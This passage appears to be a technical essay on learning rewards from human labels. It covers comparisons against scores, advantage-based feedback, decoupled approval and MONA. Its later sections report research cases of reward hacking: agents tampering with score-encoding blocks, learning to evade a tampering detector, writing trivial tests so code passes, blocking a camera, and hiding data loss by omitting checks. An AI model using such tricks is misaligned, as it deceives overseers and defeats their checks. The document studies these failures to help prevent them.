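Whitfill and Slocum tried to collect the missing information by asking labelers to read two replies, choose the better one and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. An improvement worth $5 to someone then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each. Ordinary rating scales don't allow this, since a rating of 5 needn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. The method assumes that an extra dollar always means the same to the person who pays it. If so, and if the labels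 are accurate and cover everything, training on the amounts finds the best available model.

Five labelers gave such answers for over 25,000 pairs of replies. For some labels, they compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a price. They said this made each label take roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a reply. The researchers then used the labels and some simulated ones in three tests.

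Whitfill and Slocum set up pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could also say which model she preferred overall. Training on her stated amounts, meaning how large she said each improvement was, favoured the right model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for training on her choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the stated amounts gave an acceptable answer 91.67% of the time and the choices 33.33%, with ties counted as acceptable for both. Choices alone were therefore usually good enough, but the stated amounts were much more reliable when the two methods gave different answers.

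In the second test, a reward model served as the judge and supplied either the exact difference in reward between two replies or only which reply was better. The chatbot trained on exact differences reached a mean reward 50% higher than the one trained only on which reply was better. After 2,000 training steps, it was ahead of where the other was after more than 14,000. This shows how useful exact differences would be if judges made no errors, the condition real judges are least likely to meet.

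The third test used the real labels in ordinary chatbot training, and the gains were smaller. The two methods favoured the preferred reply about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of cases, barely better than a coin toss. When each case was weighted by the stated amount, the model trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the model trained on choices scored 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained on choices did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of its comparisons and the other won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum tested statistical significance only in the first experiment, so the Arena-Hard result could be partly due to chance.

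None of this shows that people can estimate the value of a plan. The labelers judged finished chat replies, and they could see the whole difference between a good reply and a bad one on the screen. To compare the expected values of Plan A and Plan B, a labeler would need to know each plan's possible outcomes, how likely each outcome is, and how good or bad it would be.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments don't differ much, but a labeler on about $15 an hour might have trouble imagining what a company would pay to keep its customer records. In a separate check on a small set of examples, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

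### The case for comparisons

Later studies mostly support Christiano and colleagues' decision to ask for comparisons instead of scores. One judge's 7 can be another's 5, and the same judge may become stricter over an afternoon. Designers can correct for a judge who always uses a wider range of numbers than her colleagues, as Whitfill and Slocum did by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. A scale that drifts from day to day is much harder to correct.

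In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for both comparisons and scores. On a variety of tasks, each comparison was less noisy than a score and typically took less time. Each comparison also gave less information, so the better method depended on how much less noisy the comparisons were. When comparisons were reliable enough, they led to more accurate final estimates.

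Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts evaluate 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each category. The same experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also chose the better of two paintings from the same set. Rankings from comparisons scored 0.795 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, while rankings from ratings scored 0.697. Comparisons tended to help most on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

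The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of both. Unlike a plan, a painting has no probability of failure. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since five experts may agree about a plan because they all missed the exposed records.

Tests with language models in the role of judge point the same way, though people may behave differently:

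- *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether such judges could recognise the reply that made better use of what a user had said before. When the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the scores separated the two replies in 63.0% of pairs and were tied in 35.9%. When they saw both replies together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time.
- Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how much of the variation in benchmark results reflects real differences between AI systems. With a single judge who gives scores, more questions can't raise this share above a ceiling, because the judge's liking for a particular system affects every question. The ceiling on one chat benchmark was between 0.600 and 0.798 for scores, depending on the pool of judges, and 0.986 for comparisons.

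Comparisons have biases of their own. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Designers can cancel this by showing each pair in both orders, but other biases remain. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that judge recorded speech. One model's scores hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, but in direct comparisons it preferred the padded clip only about 7% of the time. Similarly, a judge who has to pick between two about equally good plans may pick the one with the more confident prose. Scores, or the option of calling a tie, would at least have shown that the plans were close.

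Comparisons can also train a reward model better than scores, even when the scores are exact. Christiano and colleagues tried a simulated judge that gave the true total reward for each clip, and this worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks. They thought the scale of the rewards varied too much for the reward model to learn easily. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

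### Adding a little strength

A simple middle ground between bare comparisons and exact numbers is to ask judges whether each preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that many datasets already contain this information and that people often find it easier to give than a number. In the example with the cautious and the polished agent, one "strong" and two "weak" labels would show designers that the database might matter more than the other two tasks together. But if "strong" covers both a loss of 20 and a loss of 200, designers can't use the labels to decide between avoiding one large loss and avoiding several smaller ones.

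Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer preference strength from response times instead of asking judges for it, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Since some judges are faster than others, the method sorts each judge's comparisons by response time separately. It then fits utilities so that the preferred option always has the higher utility and faster choices correspond to larger differences. It uses only the order of the response times, so an unusually long pause has limited effect. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data.

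For plans, response time has much the same weakness as the share of choices. A judge can spot a spelling mistake in a second, but she might need ten minutes to realise that a setting leaves the records open. Her slow answer would count as a weak preference. Kaufmann and colleagues also used agreement between annotators as a sign of preference strength, and a hidden risk would distort that measure too. Asking the judge directly how strong her preference is avoids the problem once she has found the risk.

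If judges do give amounts, designers can check whether the amounts add up. A judge who would pay $5 to get Plan A instead of Plan B, and $3 to get Plan B instead of Plan C, should be willing to pay $8 to get Plan A instead of Plan C. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), an audit of preferences that language models state in money, notes that a judge can rank everything consistently and still give amounts that don't add up.

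Ratings and comparisons can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao, Lin and colleagues used comparisons to rank the paintings, then used the ratings on which experts agreed most closely to fix the scale. Two standard ways of converting the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average without those ratings and by 0.16 with them.

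Goldberger and Rudi combine ratings and comparisons to find the best few items in a large pool with a limited number of judgments. Judges start mostly with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to separate the promising items from the rest, then gradually shift to comparisons to put the promising ones in order. Comparisons are wasteful at the start because many pairs contain two poor items, while ratings are inefficient for telling good items apart.

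An agent that drafts 20 plans for the database creates 190 possible pairs. If a judge first rated the plans and discarded 15, only ten pairs would be left to compare. Judges may interpret a thumbs-up differently, so designers would have to define it for them. But the ratings also give some information about how good the plans are on average, which comparisons alone can't provide.

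## When "better" or "worse" is enough

A judge who can't put a number on a plan can often still say whether it is better or worse than something she knows. This directional judgment depends on her reference point as much as on the plan. Suppose three judges each compare Plan A, whose expected value is 9.4, with something different.

| Reference point | Its value | Label for Plan A |
|---|---|---|
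| Leaving the database on the old server | 0 | better |
| What the agent usually proposes for such a move | 11 | worse |
| The last plan the agent proposed | 9 | better |

All three judges are right. But if the designers pool the labels without recording the reference points, they will train a reward model as if the judges disagreed about Plan A.

A company deciding whether to let Plan A run needs the first comparison. The second is the most useful for training because of how training uses labels.

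### How a direction trains an agent

Many agents learn by a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy slightly after each scored action:

1. The policy gives every available action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.
2. The training program works out the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. This is the direction in which to change the network's internal settings to make that action more likely.
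3. The program multiplies the gradient by the action's score and moves the settings by a small fraction of the result.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the settings, α for the small fraction and *f* for the score. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

Now add a constant *c* to every score. On average, this changes the update by

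$$\mathbb{E}\left[c \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\right] = c \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = c \, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = c \, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the program can't make every action more likely at once, and the constant cancels. It can even differ between situations, provided it is the same for every action within a situation. Designers can therefore subtract the value of the situation from each score without changing the average update. The remainder is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation:

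$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the agent proposes Plan A and Plan B equally often, and a single setting controls the choice. Under the usual formula, the gradient is +0.5 after Plan A and −0.5 after Plan B. A positive update makes Plan A more likely. Plan A is worth 9.4 and Plan B is worth 11.72, so the average is 10.56.

| Kind of score | Score for A | Score for B | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
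|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9.4 | 11.72 | +4.70 | −5.86 | −0.58 |
| Expected value plus 50 | 59.4 | 61.72 | +29.70 | −30.86 | −0.58 |
| Advantage | −1.16 | +1.16 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Better or worse than usual | −1 | +1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Better or worse than the old server | +1 | +1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The first four rows all move the agent towards Plan B on average. But with expected values, each update favours whichever plan the agent has just proposed. The net push towards Plan B is only the small difference between large opposing updates, so training needs many labels. With advantages or their signs, every update moves the agent towards Plan B.

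In the last row, both plans are better than leaving the database alone, so both get +1, a constant that cancels. A judge can therefore give perfectly accurate labels against the status quo and teach the agent nothing about which plan to prefer. The agent's usual behaviour is a better reference because its average value lies between the values of its best and worst plans, so some plans will be above it and some below unless they are all equally good.

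Uesato and colleagues used the same cancellation to protect training from tampering. Suppose an agent finds a button that adds 50 to whatever score comes next. In ordinary training, the bonus is credited to the button press, so the agent learns to press the button. In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and receives a score for the other. The bonus is then credited to an action unrelated to the button press, so it averages out. Their proof covers only tampering that raises all scores equally.

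### What the sign leaves out

A "worse" label counts the same whether the plan is slightly untidy or loses customer records. Suppose an adjustment to the policy improves the agent's plans for nine tasks by 1 point each and worsens its plan for a tenth by 50. Judges label the changes "better" nine times and "worse" once. Counted as +1 and −1, the labels add up to +8, so training favours the adjustment, although it changes the total value by 9 − 50 = −41.

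As with the cautious and the polished agent, the problem arises because one network handles every task. If the policy were a table with separate probabilities for each situation, training could keep the nine improvements and leave out the tenth change. Judges would then only need to say whether each change was better or worse, however large the loss from the tenth. A large network is closer to such a table than a small one.

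Signs can also be enough when gains and losses are of similar size. If more tasks gain than lose, the signs are certain to agree with the total value as long as

$$\frac{\text{largest loss}}{\text{smallest gain}} < \frac{\text{number of gains}}{\text{number of losses}}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 9, so a loss of 8 would not have changed the verdict. The difference between two ways of formatting a report is probably within such a limit, but differences between plans that can lose a database exceed it.

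Judges can make mistakes as long as they are right more often than wrong. If a judge gives the wrong direction 10% of the time, her average label is 0.8 times the correct one, and if she does so 40% of the time, it is 0.2 times the correct one. The agent still learns in the right direction, but it needs many more labels. If she is wrong more than 50% of the time, more labels make the agent worse. Judges must be right more often than wrong in each kind of situation separately, including when they judge plans that would expose the records.

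The label also has to describe the plan's expected value. If a plan gains 1 unit of value in nine runs out of ten and loses 50 in the other, judges who label single runs will mostly label it "better" even though it loses value on average, which is the same nine-against-one problem within a single task.

### What live feedback measures

Researchers trained agents with simple approval long before they applied the idea to language models. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had human trainers watch an agent play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval of its moves. The agent learned to predict these signals and always chose the move it predicted would get the most approval. It did not add up approval over future moves, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers had already taken long-term effects into account.

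By its third game, the agent trained on human approval was clearing about 66 lines, while none of the other methods in the comparison cleared more than five. After 3,000 games of practice, though, the best of those methods reached 586,103 lines, far above the agent's peak.

Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the predictions didn't have to be accurate, as long as they ranked the actions in the same order as the trainer would. A later version with a deep neural network, *Deep TAMER* (2017), learned the Atari game Bowling from nine trainers. After 15 minutes of training, every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

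TAMER treats a label as a fixed score for an action. Knox and Stone suspected that this was wrong, because trainers would expect more as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants were told that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to +50.

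| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the same step in a dog that had been bad and to punish it in the others. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. The middle row fits that conclusion less well than the first. If a dog always takes the "alright" route, the route is exactly as good as usual and its advantage is zero, yet people marked it down. They may have been comparing the route with the shortest safe path as well as with the dog's habits.

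The researchers then built COACH, an algorithm that uses the person's label as the score *f* in the policy gradient. One of them taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. This showed that the method could work on a real robot, but a co-author's success is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

The same robot lost a trained behavior when an algorithm treated a direction as a fixed score. Under TAMER, the trainer taught it to stay put near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. When she later gave it a single reward for staying, it drove off. TAMER treated that reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was, and the estimate fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

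*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks. It used only −1, 0 or +1 as feedback labels, and these set only the direction of each update.

### Preferences that measure advantage

Comparisons between clips can contain the same kind of information. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look at regret instead, which is how much value the agent's choices gave up compared with the best available ones:

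$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed, measured against the best possible policy instead of the agent's own.

They illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car swerves away from a wall and scrapes it. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has more reward, but most people would surely prefer the second.

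To test the idea, the researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. Regret predicted the choices better than reward, with a prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. On average, the regret model gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for reward and 50% for a coin toss, so both models predicted individual answers poorly.

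If preferences reflect advantage, many reward models have learned advantage, and their designers have mistaken it for reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this does no harm when the advantages are learned perfectly. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises its total score still takes the best action everywhere. It also learns faster, because each score already reflects an action's future effects.

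Learned scores are imperfect, however, and comparisons can't establish where zero lies. This was harmless for Christiano and colleagues because their tasks had a fixed length, so any offset changed every total by the same amount. But a database move might take ten steps or forty. If the scores are all 1 too high, the agent can raise its total by checking the same copy repeatedly and never finishing, and if they are all 1 too low, it has a reason to stop early. The cancellation in the policy gradient doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when each score is used for the action it describes, whereas this agent adds up scores over a number of steps that it controls.

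Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. One agent maximised their sum, as if they were rewards, and the other took the highest-scoring action at each step. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better agent was the one the researchers expected based on whether going round in a circle could earn a positive total and whether the task was supposed to end.

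They partly fixed this by extending the clips past the end of the task with steps that had a reward of zero, which gave the reward model a zero to learn from. The best score in each situation then moved closer to zero but did not reach it.

Chatbot training usually avoids the problem by treating each reply as a complete task. Designers who train an agent over many steps can't rely on that.

### Asking for the right comparison

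If a judge's answer depends on her reference point, designers should be able to change her answer by changing the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

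The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices towards reward by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already fairly close to regret without it. Each group had only nine people.

In a version where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to take into account where the van happened to end up. Instead, the clearest effect was that people judged the decisions more. Designers should therefore test a question before they rely on it.

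Teaching people to compute regret worked better in the domain where they learned it. There, the ten people who had been taught followed regret significantly more closely than a control group. The effect disappeared when they had to apply the calculation in a new domain, and the researchers suspect that the effort had tired them out.

For plans, it may be simpler to show the judge the reference point. She can hardly know what the agent usually proposes for a database move unless the designers show her a few of its recent plans.

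### Single good-or-bad labels today

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce labels with no stated reference point, but current methods can still train on them by adding one afterwards.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains language models on single replies marked desirable or undesirable. It compares how much training has raised a reply's probability with the average increase across the model's replies. Designers can give undesirable replies more weight. In the nine-against-one example, counting each "worse" ten times would turn +8 into −1 and reject the adjustment. The same weight would reject an adjustment whose only loss was 0.1, so a single weight can't replace information about the size of each gain or loss.

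In group relative policy optimisation, the agent attempts one task several times, and the program subtracts the group's average score, which serves as the reference, from each attempt's score. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, mostly with automatic checks instead of human judges.

Suppose a judge marks ten plans as good (1) or bad (0), and three are good. Subtracting the average, 0.3, gives each good plan +0.7 and each bad one −0.3. Once nine out of ten are good, a good plan gets only +0.1 and a bad one −0.9. (The full method also rescales these numbers.) The judge's standard hasn't changed, but subtracting the average turns her labels into comparisons with the agent's current behaviour. When all ten plans are good, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing more until she raises her standard.

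MONA is the recent method most similar to TAMER. Farquhar and colleagues also had the agent maximise far-sighted approval one step at a time. Knox and Stone chose this design to make learning easier, while Farquhar and colleagues chose it for safety, since the agent gains nothing by preparing a later step that the overseer would not understand. In 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems that existed then, because they considered the risks from those systems limited and thought the design might reduce performance.

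### When labels go stale

A label that compares a plan with the agent's usual behaviour can become wrong even if the plan stays the same. Suppose the agent can also propose a hurried copy worth 2, and at first does so 90% of the time. Its plans then average about 2.9, and judges correctly label both Plan A and Plan B "better". After some training, it proposes Plan B 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. The average is now about 11.1, so Plan A is now "worse".

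A reward model trained only on the early labels can't distinguish Plan A from Plan B, because both were labeled "better". If designers add the later labels to the same dataset, Plan A will have both "better" and "worse" labels, and the reward model will rate it as about average.

If the agent's average rises, a plan labeled "worse" than the old average is also worse than the new one. A "better" label may become wrong, and designers can't update it by calculation. They know that Plan A and the new average are both higher than the old average, but not which of the two is higher. A "worse" label can also become wrong if the plan's value depends on the agent's skill, as with the live move that a clumsy agent would bungle.

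Designers can check for stale labels by mixing some old plans with new ones and asking judges to compare them all with the agent's current plans. If many of the old labels switch between "better" and "worse", the reward model needs new data. Designers can also check the reward model's predictions for the agent's latest plans. Advantages average to zero under the current policy, a fact that *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses to prove that a variant of COACH converges. If the model predicts "better" for 95 plans out of 100, its reference point is probably out of date. But the other five plans could also be bad enough to offset the 95, so someone should read them.

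Knox and Stone's remedy was to give recent labels more weight, which works if judges keep supplying them. Storing each label with its reference point and the version of the agent that wrote the plan also helps designers discard outdated ones. Direct comparisons between two plans stay valid longer, because a better agent doesn't change the order of Plan A and Plan B unless its skill affects one of them more than the other.

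## Judging a plan by forecast or by outcome

A judge can label Plan B by what she expects it to do, or wait until the agent has carried it out and label the result. If she waits, she doesn't need a list of possible outcomes or their probabilities. If the new server loses records for a reason she had never heard of, her label will still reflect the loss.

A single result is weak evidence of a risky plan's value, though. Most runs of Plan B would get a label of +14 and a few would get −100. Over many runs the labels average out to the right value, but they vary so much that a company would need about 200 runs of each plan to clearly distinguish the 2.32-point gap between Plan A and Plan B from chance.

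The agent can also influence what the judge sees of the result. Suppose Plan B ends with the agent comparing the old and new databases, and a data loss would go unnoticed without that comparison. If the agent leaves it out, it loses data just as often, but every run looks like a success and gets +14. Judged by results, this version scores 2.28 points higher than the original. A judge who read both versions beforehand could have marked this one down for the missing comparison.

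A label based on a forecast gives the agent no reason to hide losses afterwards, but it does give the agent a reason to write plans that sound better than they are. The label also reflects any mistakes the judge makes about servers.

### Scoring an action the agent doesn't take

The crudest way to influence a label is to change it after the judge has given it. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval, their method of scoring one action while the agent carries out another, to remove the incentive for this. Each training step runs as follows:

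1. In situation *s*, the agent draws an action *a* and a query *k* independently from its policy.
2. It carries out *a*, which leads to a new situation *s*′.
3. The judge scores *k*. Her true score is δ(*s*, *k*), but the agent receives this plus *c*(*s*′), which is whatever its tampering has added.
4. The training program updates the policy as if the agent had taken *k*.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left[\delta(s,k) + c(s')\right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

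Ordinary training on approval uses the same formula with *k* = *a*, so an action that leads to a high *c*(*s*′) gets credit for it. When the agent draws *a* and *k* separately, *c*(*s*′) is independent of *k*, so it cancels on average, as a constant would.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every score equally. An agent could break this assumption by editing the judge's guidelines so that they recommend editing the guidelines. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work if the agent is unlikely enough to try such an action at any one step, but they did not prove this.

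In their apple-collecting experiment, the distance between two blocks in the 3D world encoded the score the agent received, so the agent could change that score by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They tested approval with policy gradients and with Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action and usually takes the highest-valued one.

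| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard training on rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The policy gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, which each agent maximised one step at a time. These agents did not seek out blocks, but without decoupling they would throw one if they came across it while collecting apples. The researchers warn that the benefit of looking only one step ahead probably depends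 on the task.

They also tried to penalise tampering directly. They trained a detector that missed no tampering when they tested it on a separate agent. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it and tampered in 84% of episodes.

All of these approval scores came from a simulated judge. Uesato and colleagues say they assumed accurate approval and left how to obtain it to later work. Decoupling makes accurate approval harder to give, because the judge often has to score an action the agent never takes. That action has no result for her to observe, so her label has to be a forecast.

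### Looking one step ahead

An agent can also earn a good label without tampering with it, by using its early steps to make its later ones look successful. Leaving out the database comparison is a simple case. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two of the steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. It looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation:

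$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_t,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\right] \right)$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the second term with a judgment:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a) \right)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The first formula accounts for the future through the rewards the agent later receives, and the second through the judge's forecast. Filan (2025), who interviewed the co-author David Lindner, describes MONA as optimising actions against a person's sense of whether they are generally good.

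Suppose the company has the agent write a set of checks for the database move and then carry out the move. The judge rates the checks from 0 to 1, and the reward for the move is the share of checks it passes.

| Checks | Judge's rating | Share passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training maximises the total, so it teaches the agent to write weak checks. MONA trains the first step on the rating alone, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. It then learns separately to pass them. The judge only has to rate weak checks lower than thorough ones, and doesn't need to realise that weak checks would make the move look better.

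If she rated the weak checks higher, MONA would train the agent to write them. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a later deception, but the agent can still get a higher rating by making the current step look better than it is. An explanation of the step can help the judge, but it also gives the agent another chance to mislead her. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the judge to assess accurately. If the agent submits a complete plan for the database move and she scores it once, the whole plan is one step, and MONA won't help her find a flaw in it.

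### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The researchers' first experiment resembles the example with the checks. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agents trained with MONA received the same scores as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

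Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so its program passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher scores than MONA during training but worse results on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but they got no extra reward for them.

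One shortcut remained open to both. In the second step, a program could recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. MONA does not discourage this because it takes only one step.

In the grid world where Farquhar and colleagues tested noisy estimates, the agent could also earn more by blocking a camera than by doing the intended task. The designers wanted it to push one of two boxes into a hole, which the camera watched. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for every move, and the task ended once the camera saw a box go in. Pushing in one box in 8 moves earned 0.92, but the agent could earn 1.75 in 25 moves if it first blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both.

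An agent that looked only one step ahead did not learn to block the camera. Moving a box in front of the camera earned no immediate reward. It earned no approval either, because approval was an estimate of how well the intended behaviour would go from each position. The more steps the agent optimised over, the more often it blocked the camera.

Noisy approval makes this horizon harder to choose. One step was enough when approval was accurate, but with noise the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which moved it closer to the horizons at which it found the trick. The researchers could pick a setting in between because they could see when the agent was cheating, whereas designers who can't see this would have to guess. Longer horizons became safe when the trick required three boxes instead of one, but designers would need to know about the trick to take advantage of that.

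MONA also worked on an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training. The agent stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent that started from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the agent to use applicants' nationality despite a monitor, whereas MONA did not.

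### Six ways to obtain approval

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model (one that no longer learned) finished the task, and its score became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate its first step with its own later steps, but it soon learned to steer the frozen model, and the decisions again depended on nationality. The researchers note that this set-up is related to decoupled approval. Separating the agent from the source of its score was not enough, because the score still came from an outcome the agent could influence.

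They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The judge predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves of steps that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next.
3. She leaves the prediction to somebody better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen.
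4. She finishes the task herself, in a realistic simulator or in reality, and uses the score she gets.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and she uses its score.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and she calculates approval from the final reward just as ordinary training would.

The researchers used the second in their experiments with language models. The third extends the range of plans that can win approval, but the judge's estimate then depends on which outcome the predictors are forecasting. If traders bet on whether the company will record the database move as a success, some may notice that weak checks make this more likely and bid up the price of the plan with weak checks. The judge will see only the high price, and will reward the agent for a trick she doesn't know about.

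In the fourth, the judge might complete a deception by accident, though she would not do so knowingly. For example, the agent might leave her a script called "verify" that only counts the files. If she runs it, sees no errors and records a success, the agent earns approval for setting up a trick that she completed.

The fifth prevents only tricks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. With a perfect simulator, it would create much the same incentives as ordinary training. The sixth is equivalent to ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues base this order mostly on argument. They tested the frozen model and forecasts without outcomes, but left a comparison of all six in a realistic setting to later research.

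### Good plans that nobody understands

A judge who rates plans by forecast won't approve a plan whose advantages she can't see, so AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. If the inventive route in Plan B worked for reasons that no database expert understood, judges would prefer Plan A, and the agent would stop proposing Plan B, though training on outcomes might have preserved it. Because judges must see a plan's advantages to approve it, MONA discards both useful and harmful plans that nobody understands.

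The agent can still become better than its judge. Suppose approval equals the value that an expert could achieve if she took over after each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the step with the highest total of reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert. If approval instead reflected how well an ideal agent could continue, MONA would find the best possible policy. Both results assume that the judge's numbers are exact, and the database plans show that exact numbers are hard to provide.

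For the systems of early 2025, the researchers recommended trying better monitoring before MONA, except when designers can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all. Training an agent on both a monitor's verdicts and the final outcome can teach it to avoid detection, as happened when Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector.

An agent trained with MONA may still cheat over several steps. The first step may earn high approval by chance, or the model may have learned to cheat this way before MONA training. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA gives the agent no further incentive to do so.

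### Replacing exact approval with a learned judge

The approval in the camera experiment was calculated from known good behaviour. In practice, it would have to come from people or from a model trained on their labels. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculated approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to a run with the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a run that cheated. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

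| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
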